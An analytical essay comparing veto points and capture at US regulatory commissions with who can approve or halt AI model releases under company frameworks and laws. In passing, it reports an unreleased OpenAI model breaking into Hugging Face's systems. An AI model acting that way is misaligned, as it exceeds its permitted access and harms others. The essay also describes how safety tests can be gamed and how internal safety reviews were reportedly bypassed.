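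On December 1, 2026, a Senate committee approved two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission in a party-line vote. If the full Senate confirms them, the commission will have four members, two from each party. It will be able to act again, but only unanimously, so each member will have a veto that no single member has when all six seats are full. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* that former Republican commissioners had urged the Senate to hurry, warning that Democrats, who take over the Senate in January, could block the nominees "indefinitely".

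### A board of five with two members left

Agencies sometimes try to keep working without a quorum. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which rules on disputes between employers and unions, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In December 2007 it had four members, and two were about to leave. The four delegated the board's powers to a group of three, because the law let two members act as that group's quorum. The third member's appointment expired days later. The remaining two, a Democrat and a Republican, then decided nearly 600 cases.

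In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the two remaining members of the National Labor Relations Board had lacked the authority to decide cases on their own. The majority held that a group exercising the board's delegated powers had to keep three members, because otherwise the board's quorum rule would mean little. The four dissenters thought the law's wording allowed the arrangement and saw no reason to prefer a reading that left the board unable to act.

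The board's two members came from different parties and could decide a case only when they agreed, so neither party had taken over the board. The ruling still matters for capture, because the same manoeuvre would let any two allies run a board of five. The ruling prevented that, but it also cast doubt on hundreds of decisions that members from both parties had supported.

A president can also try to fill the seats without the Senate, because the Constitution allows temporary appointments while the Senate is in recess. In January 2012 the Senate was meeting every few days but planned to do no business at those sessions. President Obama treated the gaps between them as one long recess and appointed three NLRB members, without whom the board would have had no quorum.

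In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the president's recess appointments to the National Labor Relations Board. It held that the Senate is in session when it says it is, provided it can conduct business, and that a three-day break is too short for a recess appointment. The ruling stopped a president from filling a board alone, but it also made it easier for senators to disable a board by refusing to confirm anyone.

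### Firing commissioners at will

Until recently, Congress could protect the members of many commissions from dismissal. The Supreme Court upheld this power in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a case that arose after President Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, fired a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission.

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, leaving two Republicans. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A district judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let her removal stand while it considered the case.

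On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down FTC members' protection from removal by 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority held that the president must be able to remove people who exercise the president's executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the court upheld its governors' protection the same day in *Trump v. Cook*. The court left open whether a president can directly remove lower-ranking officials appointed by agency heads.

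Justice Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that a president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing every member from the other party. These rules usually set only a maximum. If no more than three of five members may belong to one party, a commission with three Republicans and two empty seats complies. When Democrats objected in November 2026 that the president was filling only Republican seats, Senator Ted Cruz replied that nothing requires a president to nominate in pairs, according to TV Technology's *Senate Commerce Committee Approves Thumann Severs for FCC Commissioner*. Similarly, a charter that limits product managers to three of a release committee's five seats doesn't guarantee that anyone else will fill the other two.

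### Two safety commissions after the removals

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order recalls of dangerous goods. In May 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic commissioners without citing a cause. They had just voted to keep the administration's cost-cutting team from entering the building to fire staff (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*, 2026). A judge reinstated them in June 2025, and the Supreme Court let Trump remove them again in July. An appeals court upheld the removals in September 2026, and the judge closed the case on November 30.

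That left two Republicans, who could act as a quorum for only six months. In August 2025 they delegated nearly all the commission's authority to one of them, acting chairman Peter Feldman, and the other then resigned. Feldman wrote that the delegation would avoid disrupting the agency's safety mission, according to Mondaq's *No Quorum No More* (2026). The delegation resembles the NLRB's attempt, except that it left one person in charge instead of two. The ruling in *New Process Steel* depended on the wording of a different law, so it doesn't settle whether this delegation was legal, and no court had ruled on the question by May 2026.

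Feldman ran the CPSC alone for about a year. Two more Republicans then joined, restoring the quorum on September 8, 2026, and in November Trump nominated Feldman as permanent chairman. The commission now has three Republicans and two vacancies.

It is hard to say whether this weakened the agency. Brien Lorenze, then its executive director and now a commissioner, told senators in June 2026 that monthly recalls had risen by 73% and warnings issued without a company's cooperation by 159%, according to Mondaq's *Senate Begins Process To Approve Nominations* (2026). But former employees feared that the agency was weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026). They could both be right, because a rise in recalls is good evidence that the new leadership didn't stop enforcing the law, but it doesn't show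 how many dangerous products the agency missed.

In June 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member and former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but he didn't remove all of its Democrats. The commission never lost its quorum, and by March 2026 it had five members again, including two appointed by President Biden.

The NRC's procedures have changed more than its party balance. A May 2025 executive order told the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) explains that the order enforces its deadlines by limiting the fees the agency can recover. If the NRC missed a deadline, it would lose money, but the reactor would not be licensed automatically.

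In November 2026 the NRC also published a rule narrowing the work of its independent panel of reactor safety advisers. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the commission would no longer have to send reactor licence renewal applications to the panel. The panel would also lose its right to recommend new regulations and get an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless it draws significant objections. The panel's chairman has endorsed it, and the commission can still request particular reviews. All five commissioners would keep their votes, but less outside advice would reach them unless they asked for it, much as McCubbins, Noll and Weingast would expect of politicians who wanted faster approvals.

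Bradley Crowell, one of the Biden appointees, told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had met its ambitious schedules partly because it was reviewing applications nearly one at a time, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. He worried about what would happen when several arrived together. His concern matches the overloaded reviewer that Aghion and Tirole describe. Another commissioner, Douglas Weaver, replied that the NRC was changing how it reviewed reactors, not just doing the old work faster with fewer people. The evidence so far fits either view, because quick approvals could come from efficient or shallow reviews.

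### Replacing the advisers

Advisers can have something close to a veto if officials normally follow their advice. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should get and when. Once the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts a recommendation, most private insurers must cover the vaccine without charge.

On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. He accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest and said replacing every member would restore public trust. He also said that the Trump administration couldn't otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028, because the Biden administration had appointed every member, 13 of them in 2024. Two days later, he named eight replacements, several of whom had criticised vaccines or vaccine policy.

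In December 2025 the new committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns whose mothers have tested negative for the virus. It advised those parents to decide with a doctor instead. American policy had favoured vaccinating all infants since 1991. Medical groups sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts issued a preliminary ruling that suspended most of the new members' appointments and the committee's votes. He found that Kennedy had probably broken the law requiring advisory committees to be fairly balanced. An official who can dismiss advisers therefore isn't necessarily free to replace them with anyone he likes.

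Four years earlier, in March 2021, Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, had similarly dismissed all the members of two science panels, more than 40 outside experts, after the Trump administration had filled the panels. Regan said he was restoring scientific integrity because the Trump administration had barred scientists with EPA grants from serving, a policy that courts later rejected. He let the dismissed members reapply and took months to choose the new panels.

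One of these panels advises on air pollution. In 2019 most of its members supported keeping the annual limit on fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. In 2022 most of the new members recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and EPA later chose 9. The new panel had some newer studies, so the change of members may not explain the whole difference. But if the hepatitis B vote alone is evidence of capture because new members reversed old advice, then so is this recommendation.

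The two cases differ in how the officials chose replacements, though neither method guarantees good advice. An open call for candidates gives outsiders a chance to compare the people chosen with those passed over. A list published two days after a mass dismissal suggests that the officials chose the replacements before the dismissal.

### Accountability, or one faction's veto

Supporters of presidential control argue that voters can't hold anyone responsible for an agency whose leaders the president can't fire. The majority in *Slaughter* added that agencies protected from the president are still subject to politics, because the protection often just gives Congress more influence. Justice Gorsuch's concurring opinion gives the example of Humphrey, a former congressman who seems to have got his job through party loyalty and who had close ties to a lumber industry that the FTC had investigated.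 Protecting commissioners from dismissal can therefore also protect a captured regulator. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, stresses that any president gets the same power, whatever their party.

Sotomayor replied that Congress gave these commissions their powers on the understanding that members of both parties would share them. She argued that some decisions should depend on expertise and the public good as well as on who is in office. Gorsuch conceded part of this when he asked whether Congress would have delegated so much if it had known that presidents would control the result. An election gives a president authority to carry out the law, but not to change a commission's purpose, which Congress sets by statute.

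Members from the other party can be useful even if they lose every vote. At the NRC in 2010, a commissioner's written objection helped investigators reconstruct how the chairman had stopped the Yucca Mountain review. A commission whose members all depend on the same president may have nobody willing to write such an objection.

Evidence about favouritism could help separate the two accounts. Suppose the CPSC used to fine 20% of companies that reported a dangerous defect late, whether or not they had ties to the president's party. If it now fines 5% of both groups, it has become more lenient, and a president can defend that to voters. If it still fines 20% of companies without ties but only 5% of those with them, it is probably serving a faction. Equal leniency wouldn't rule out capture by industry as a whole, so researchers would also need to check whether injuries had risen and whether companies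 had lobbied for the change. Because fines are rare, researchers could look at recalls as well to get more cases.

The administration filled every seat at the NRC, whose approval it needs for the new reactors it wants, but took more than nine months to nominate anyone to the FEC, where an empty seat prevents enforcement against campaigns. This is consistent with a president using vacancies strategically, but two agencies are far too few to establish that, and the Senate caused much of the later delay. Comparing dozens of commissions under several presidents, grouped by what happens when each commission can't act, would provide much stronger evidence.

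The most direct way to test whether the selection of members explains an advisory panel's advice would be to give the same evidence to the old members, the new members, and specialists neither administration chose. If the new members disagree with both other groups and can't point to data the others missed, their selection probably explains the advice. If the specialists are also divided, replacing the members may only have exchanged one defensible opinion for another.

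How long a faction keeps control also matters. When presidents can remove commissioners at will, one faction can take over a commission more easily, but the next president can also remove its members. Long terms and protection from dismissal make a takeover slower and harder to undo. A president who can replace the commissioners after four years can reverse a bad recall policy, but can't undo a reactor accident that happened in the meantime.

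## Written rules for AI releases: who can stop a model

An AI company's own rules usually let its executives decide whether to release a model. The chief executive therefore seldom needs to replace anyone to get a different decision, whereas a president may have to replace the members of a safety commission.

Six questions help in comparing these rules. Who appoints the reviewers, who decides whether to release a model, and who can reverse that decision? Who judges whether a stricter procedure applies, what happens if nobody acts, and who can rewrite the rules? The answers show who could control a release, but not who has done so, because a chief executive who is free to ignore the reviewers may still follow their advice every time.

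### OpenAI's advisers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and planned safeguards, then recommends whether to release it. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and makes the final decision.

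OpenAI adds that its leadership can decide without the group, so the group can't "filibuster". OpenAI's advisers couldn't block a release even if they all attended and objected, whereas two members of the hypothetical five-member committee could block one by staying away from a meeting. In Tsebelis's terms, the advisers therefore aren't veto players. They may still have real authority, because a chief executive with no time to study the tests may follow the group's recommendation in nearly every case. But the chief executive can end that influence by overruling the group or by appointing different members when their terms end.

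OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different course. As with the delegated approvals discussed earlier, this is weaker than a power to approve, because opponents of a release need a majority to stop it. The framework also sets no waiting period between the chief executive's decision and the release, so directors who learn of the decision late may have to choose whether to withdraw a product that customers already use.

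Someone must first decide whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release externally, but it covers an incremental update only if the model's abilities have grown unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group has the final say in unclear cases, and its chair can make any final decision for the group. A chair who sided with a faction could therefore help it more by ruling that a model falls outside the framework than by recommending the model's release.

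OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These limits are substantial, but the chief executive has the final say on whether OpenAI has met the first two requirements.

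As with releases, the group makes a recommendation on changes to the framework and the chief executive decides. This matters most for the strictest rule, which requires OpenAI to halt further development when a model reaches the level it calls Critical. The halt lasts until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so it can end once OpenAI adopts a standard, without approval from anyone outside the company.

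In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the framework, which dated largely from 2023.

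On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's Astra model Critical for cybersecurity under the existing Preparedness Framework. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI appears not to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December.

A developer may have a good reason to revise a release rule while a model is awaiting approval. Nobody in 2023 could have specified the right safeguards for a model built in 2026. But when the same person approves both the release and the standard for it, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision corrects the rule or exempts the model from it.

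### A committee that can halt a release

Under the Preparedness Framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) had already said that the committee could delay a release.

The committee gained a firmer basis in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for several commitments. Under these commitments, the committee belongs to the foundation and can order safeguards, including a halt to a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. On safety questions, the company's directors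 may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

The committee therefore has a veto, which the advisers don't have under Appendix B, the decision-making part of the Preparedness Framework. The chief executive can't remove the veto by editing the framework, because OpenAI promised it to two states. But a release goes ahead unless the committee acts, and the committee depends on the company for most of what it knows. When the arrangement began, most of the foundation's directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The rule about the mission would be hard to enforce, because a director who wants more revenue can argue, perhaps sincerely, that revenue pays for the mission.

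In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second set of rules to meet Californian and European law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a lower bar for serious harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The document refers readers back to Appendix B for details of who makes that decision.

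OpenAI's lawyers manage changes to the newer framework. They present material changes "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, but that wording doesn't require either body to approve the changes. OpenAI has 30 days after an update to publish the changes and its reasons, so the public may learn of a looser rule only after the company has started using it.

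OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safety reviews that the company requires at each stage from training to release. Staff may take the results to the Safety Advisory Group, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. Because taking a result to the group is optional, someone chooses which results the advisers see. A faction making that choice could keep a difficult case from the advisers without appointing any of them.

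### Anthropic's two approvers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, gives the decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If both must agree, each has a veto, but the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement. The officer is an employee, and the policy doesn't specify who appoints or can remove the officer. The same person proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions under it and interprets unclear wording.

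The two approvers sign off on a *Risk Report*, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and can cover several models. Anthropic can release a new model before the next report. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the company itself decides what counts as significant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also describes a review that takes place before staff start using a new model internally.

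Under an earlier version of the policy, the two approvers told the board before going ahead. They now share their decision "promptly" after approving a report. An objection from the board may therefore come too late to prevent a release.

A stricter procedure applies when the case for going ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. The board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must then both explicitly approve the decision, whereas in the ordinary procedure it stands if they do nothing.

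The policy requires this approval only if marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision. Suppose the officer justifies a release by arguing that safeguards remove most of the danger and that rivals' models already create the rest. Two more bodies must agree only if the officer considers the point about rivals major rather than supporting. Since the officer interprets the policy, the officer has a large say in whether their own decision needs further approval. The board and the trustees still receive the report, and could object that the officer had classified the point wrongly.

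Anthropic must also get an outside review if a report covers a *highly capable* model and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report leaves out too much. A faction would have to persuade all four to avoid a review on this ground, but might need to persuade only the officer to avoid the marginal-risk procedure.

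Anthropic still decides whether a model is "highly capable." A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the second condition isn't met when AI only keeps progress at its usual pace, even if progress would have fallen to half that pace without AI. Its reason was that the trend might continue instead of accelerating. That is a reasonable argument about risk, but it also means that fewer situations require an outside review, even though the rules on who approves what stayed the same.

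A bigger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The rewrite dropped the promise to keep this commitment regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

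Anthropic now promises to delay development or release in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that the model is safe enough. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies, and in those cases it hasn't promised to wait. The company may still choose to pause in other circumstances.

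thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists this change among the criticisms that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, made of the company. The critics are right that the old policy contained a stronger stop. But under either version a decision to stop depended on company officials judging that the risk was too high, so the old promise was never a veto for anybody outside Anthropic.

### Who controls the Trust

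The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Anthropic said in 2023 that it planned to give the Trust, in stages, the power to elect a majority of the company's directors. That power may matter more than any single approval, since the directors can replace the chief executive.

Anthropic (2026) records that the trustees gained two further powers in April 2026. They can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and they must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The company still proposes the candidates. The trustees can hold out for someone better, but they are in much the same position as the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, who could accept or reject a budget but couldn't write one.

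The reviewers can't veto a release. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Their comments may arrive up to 37 days after the board and trustees received the report, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait for them before releasing a model.

The Trust can't block changes to the policy either. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees. A majority of the board could therefore abolish the trustees' right to approve a marginal-risk decision. The board is unlikely to try this if the trustees have chosen directors who think as they do, but in that case the trustees' approval is also an absorbed veto. It adds a check only when the directors disagree with the trustees, which is also when the directors have a reason to remove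 it. The trustees could respond by electing different directors, but that takes time.

According to Anthropic's 2023 description, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can also alter the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. If the requirement were 75%, for example, shareholders with just over a quarter of the votes could prevent such a change. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and the sale could move that many votes from founders and early investors to funds with other priorities. The terms may also have changed as the company prepared for the sale.

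This override could also free the company from a captured Trust. Trustees who choose their own successors could gradually become a faction, either too close to the company's managers or determined to block every release. If no one could overrule them, their independence from shareholders would make the problem permanent. The trustees' commentary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives outsiders some evidence of how the trustees' views compare with the company's.

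### Councils and executives at other developers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Tests are supposed to give a warning before a model reaches one. Under the September 2025 version, once a model has reached a level, its developers must write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate. The model can go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance function" accepts that argument. On paper, this requirement is a stronger check than OpenAI's advisory group.

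It is much less clear who controls the approval. The February 2025 version listed three internal councils that might approve a response plan, joined by "and/or". One focused on the risks of very advanced AI, another on responsibility and safety at Google DeepMind, and the third on compliance across Google. Whoever chooses which council reviews a plan can affect the outcome, even if every member votes honestly. The framework doesn't specify who appoints the members, how many must agree or who can overrule them, and it gives no body outside the company a vote.

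The review requirement also applies only after the company has concluded that a model reached a critical level, so a team that wanted to avoid the councils would do best to dispute the tests. The February 2025 version added that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, which would let executives justify a weaker rule by pointing to a competitor.

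Three other developers published frameworks in 2025: Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. The table shows their original arrangements, which the companies may have revised since.

| Developer | Who approves a release | What the rules would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (February 2025) | A senior leadership team | Release, if a model would help significantly towards a catastrophe; further development, if it would uniquely enable one |
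| Microsoft (February 2025) | The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Deployment, if the risk is still high or critical after safeguards |
| xAI (August 2025) | No named committee; "risk owners" handle particular risks | Deployment, if a model answers one in 20 or more restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons |

At Meta and Microsoft, executives judge whether safeguards have reduced a risk enough. They can decide either way without breaking a rule, so control depends mainly on who holds those jobs.

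xAI's numerical limit leaves less room for a sympathetic judgement, but somebody still has to write the test. Suppose a model answers 12 of 200 restricted questions. That is 6%, so it fails. If the team adds 100 questions that the model reliably refuses, it answers 12 of 300, or 4%, and passes. The model is exactly as dangerous as before, and the 5% limit hasn't changed. A fixed list of questions would prevent this, but developers would then have to keep the list out of the model's training.

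### Laws that mostly act after a release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't require government approval to release a model. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a model stays available even if its developer misses a reporting deadline.

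The law can still strengthen an internal veto, because a company that ignores its own published rules risks a penalty. It also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a promise to "consider" advice is much harder to break than a commitment to hold an independent vote before every release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both separated the documents they wrote for legal purposes from their broader voluntary policies. In a list of criticisms reproduced by thezvi, Calvin says that Anthropic's legal document is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Companies also have an innocent reason to write a separate legal document, since laws define risks differently from one another and from the companies.

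New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and relies mainly on disclosure, much like California's law.

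The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a government veto. Developers don't need the European Commission's permission to put a general-purpose model on the market. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand safeguards for models that pose serious risks across the EU, and to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

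If European officials do nothing, the model stays on sale. Under current American chemical regulation, by contrast, a new chemical stays off the market until EPA decides, even if the agency misses its deadline. An understaffed AI regulator would therefore suit a developer that wanted to be left alone. The developer can also offer commitments before the Commission imposes any requirements, and the Commission can accept them, make them binding and close the matter. This could save months of argument, but it lets the developer write the first proposal, and officials with little time may prefer an adequate offer to the safeguards they would have chosen.

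In the United States, federal testing before release began as a voluntary arrangement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give a government institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements provided for research and feedback but gave the institute no veto. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since accepted independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI has signed up four outside evaluators, who will be able to study its internal systems and publish findings. A bad report could embarrass the company into delaying a release but wouldn't legally require it to.

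### Proposals for a government veto

Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. In autumn 2026 the company circulated a draft bill to a few congressional offices, and it leaked. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defending the draft. Cimino said the aim was to let the Commerce Department, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards.

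Three parties would in effect have to agree before the government could stop a model, so any one of them could let it through. Suppose each would act against a dangerous model 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three would then act only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. If each would wrongly act against a safe model 10% of the time, all three would do so only once in a thousand cases. The court would probably rely on the evaluator's report, which would raise both figures. The design protects strongly against wrongful blocking but lets more dangerous models through.

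The president can fire the commerce secretary, so a president with sole power to block models could use it against a company that had fallen out of favour. A judge who asks for evidence makes that harder. But critics objected that the draft would also override state laws. Cimino replied that Anthropic wanted any override to be narrow and would revise the language, and that states should keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators and a developer's ability to shut down a model. Calvin criticised the company's responses and complained that the draft set an enormously high bar for the federal government while overriding significant parts of state law, apparently including any attempt by a state to block a dangerous deployment.

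Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He opposes a general pause but proposes a law for frontier developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

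Under the waiting period, a developer could go ahead with the work after the 60 or 90 days unless somebody had found a problem and acted on it by then. American chemical law worked in much the same way before 2016. The waiting period would be most useful if the evaluators had full access from the first day. The blocking power could stop the work for longer, but only if officials were willing to use it.

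Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". He has reason to be suspicious, because the head of a leading developer is proposing rules that would apply to his rivals. Fixed costs also take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 20% for one with $100 million. A rule that applied only to frontier developers would spare most small companies, but it could still discourage one that was about to catch up.

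The charge of capture is premature by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because so far there is only a proposal. Amodei's rules would also bind Anthropic and let the government block its training. The complaints about Anthropic's lobbying contradict each other. Sacks's charge implies entry-barrier capture, in which rules hold back the leading companies' rivals. Calvin complained that the leaked draft gave the government too little power to stop Anthropic and other developers, which is closer to corrosive capture.

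The wording of an actual bill would help settle the dispute. If the law covered only models above a high risk threshold, and officials chose and paid the evaluators, it would be hard to call the law a barrier Anthropic had built for its own benefit. If the largest developers could choose the evaluators, or help decide which competitors the law covered, Sacks would have a much stronger case.

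## The record of safety decisions at AI companies

AI companies publish few records of how they decided to release a model. Outsiders learn about these decisions mostly from company announcements, sworn testimony, named former employees and anonymous sources. A company knows what it decided but chooses what to announce. Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, but they answer only what the lawyers ask. Former employees can be franker, though some are repeating what colleagues told them. Readers can't judge the motives of an anonymous source.

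Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, because a lawsuit, a boardroom fight and a long series of resignations exposed its internal disputes. Even OpenAI's early record is patchy, because until 2024 the company asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, had about $1.7 million at stake, according to a New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back and would drop the clause. The public record from those years probably over-represents people who were angry or worried enough to take that risk.

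### The Deployment Safety Board, 2022 and 2023

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft produced one of the earliest formal sign-offs for AI models. In a policy paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said the two companies had set up the process for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Models that reached certain capabilities needed a review before their first release or use in a product. Staff documented each model's risks and tests, and the board had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. The paper is good evidence of the rules but weak evidence that everyone followed them, because Microsoft was describing its own process.

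Kokotajlo told the Times that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had been told that the safety board hadn't approved the test. He said that when the board learned of it through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. Microsoft reportedly withdrew that denial later.

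Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, drawing on interviews with insiders, later also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval. According to Windows Central's summary of that account, an independent OpenAI director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that chief executive Sam Altman had attended. Hagey's account agrees with the earlier one, but the two may rely on some of the same people, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

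If they are right, the review failed twice. The test began without the required approval, and by the time the board knew, the product would keep spreading unless somebody stopped it. Microsoft also helped run the board that was supposed to review its own product. But the board may have looked at the evidence and honestly decided that a wider release was safe. Its minutes would help settle this, and neither company appears to have published them.

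Another dispute concerned what Altman told OpenAI's directors. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, he said in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. A director who believes that a safety review has taken place has little reason to ask for one, so a false assurance, whether deliberate or mistaken, could disable the directors' oversight without changing anybody's vote.

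The best evidence concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. In May 2026, the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI heard a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati answered no when asked whether he had been telling the truth. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and reports that the company's top lawyer denied having said this.

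Murati took part in the conversation and testified under oath, so she is a better source than someone repeating office talk. But she now runs a rival AI company, and Musk, whose lawyers were trying to discredit Altman, owns another. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman defended his honesty on the stand. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't show whether the jurors believed Murati about the lawyers.

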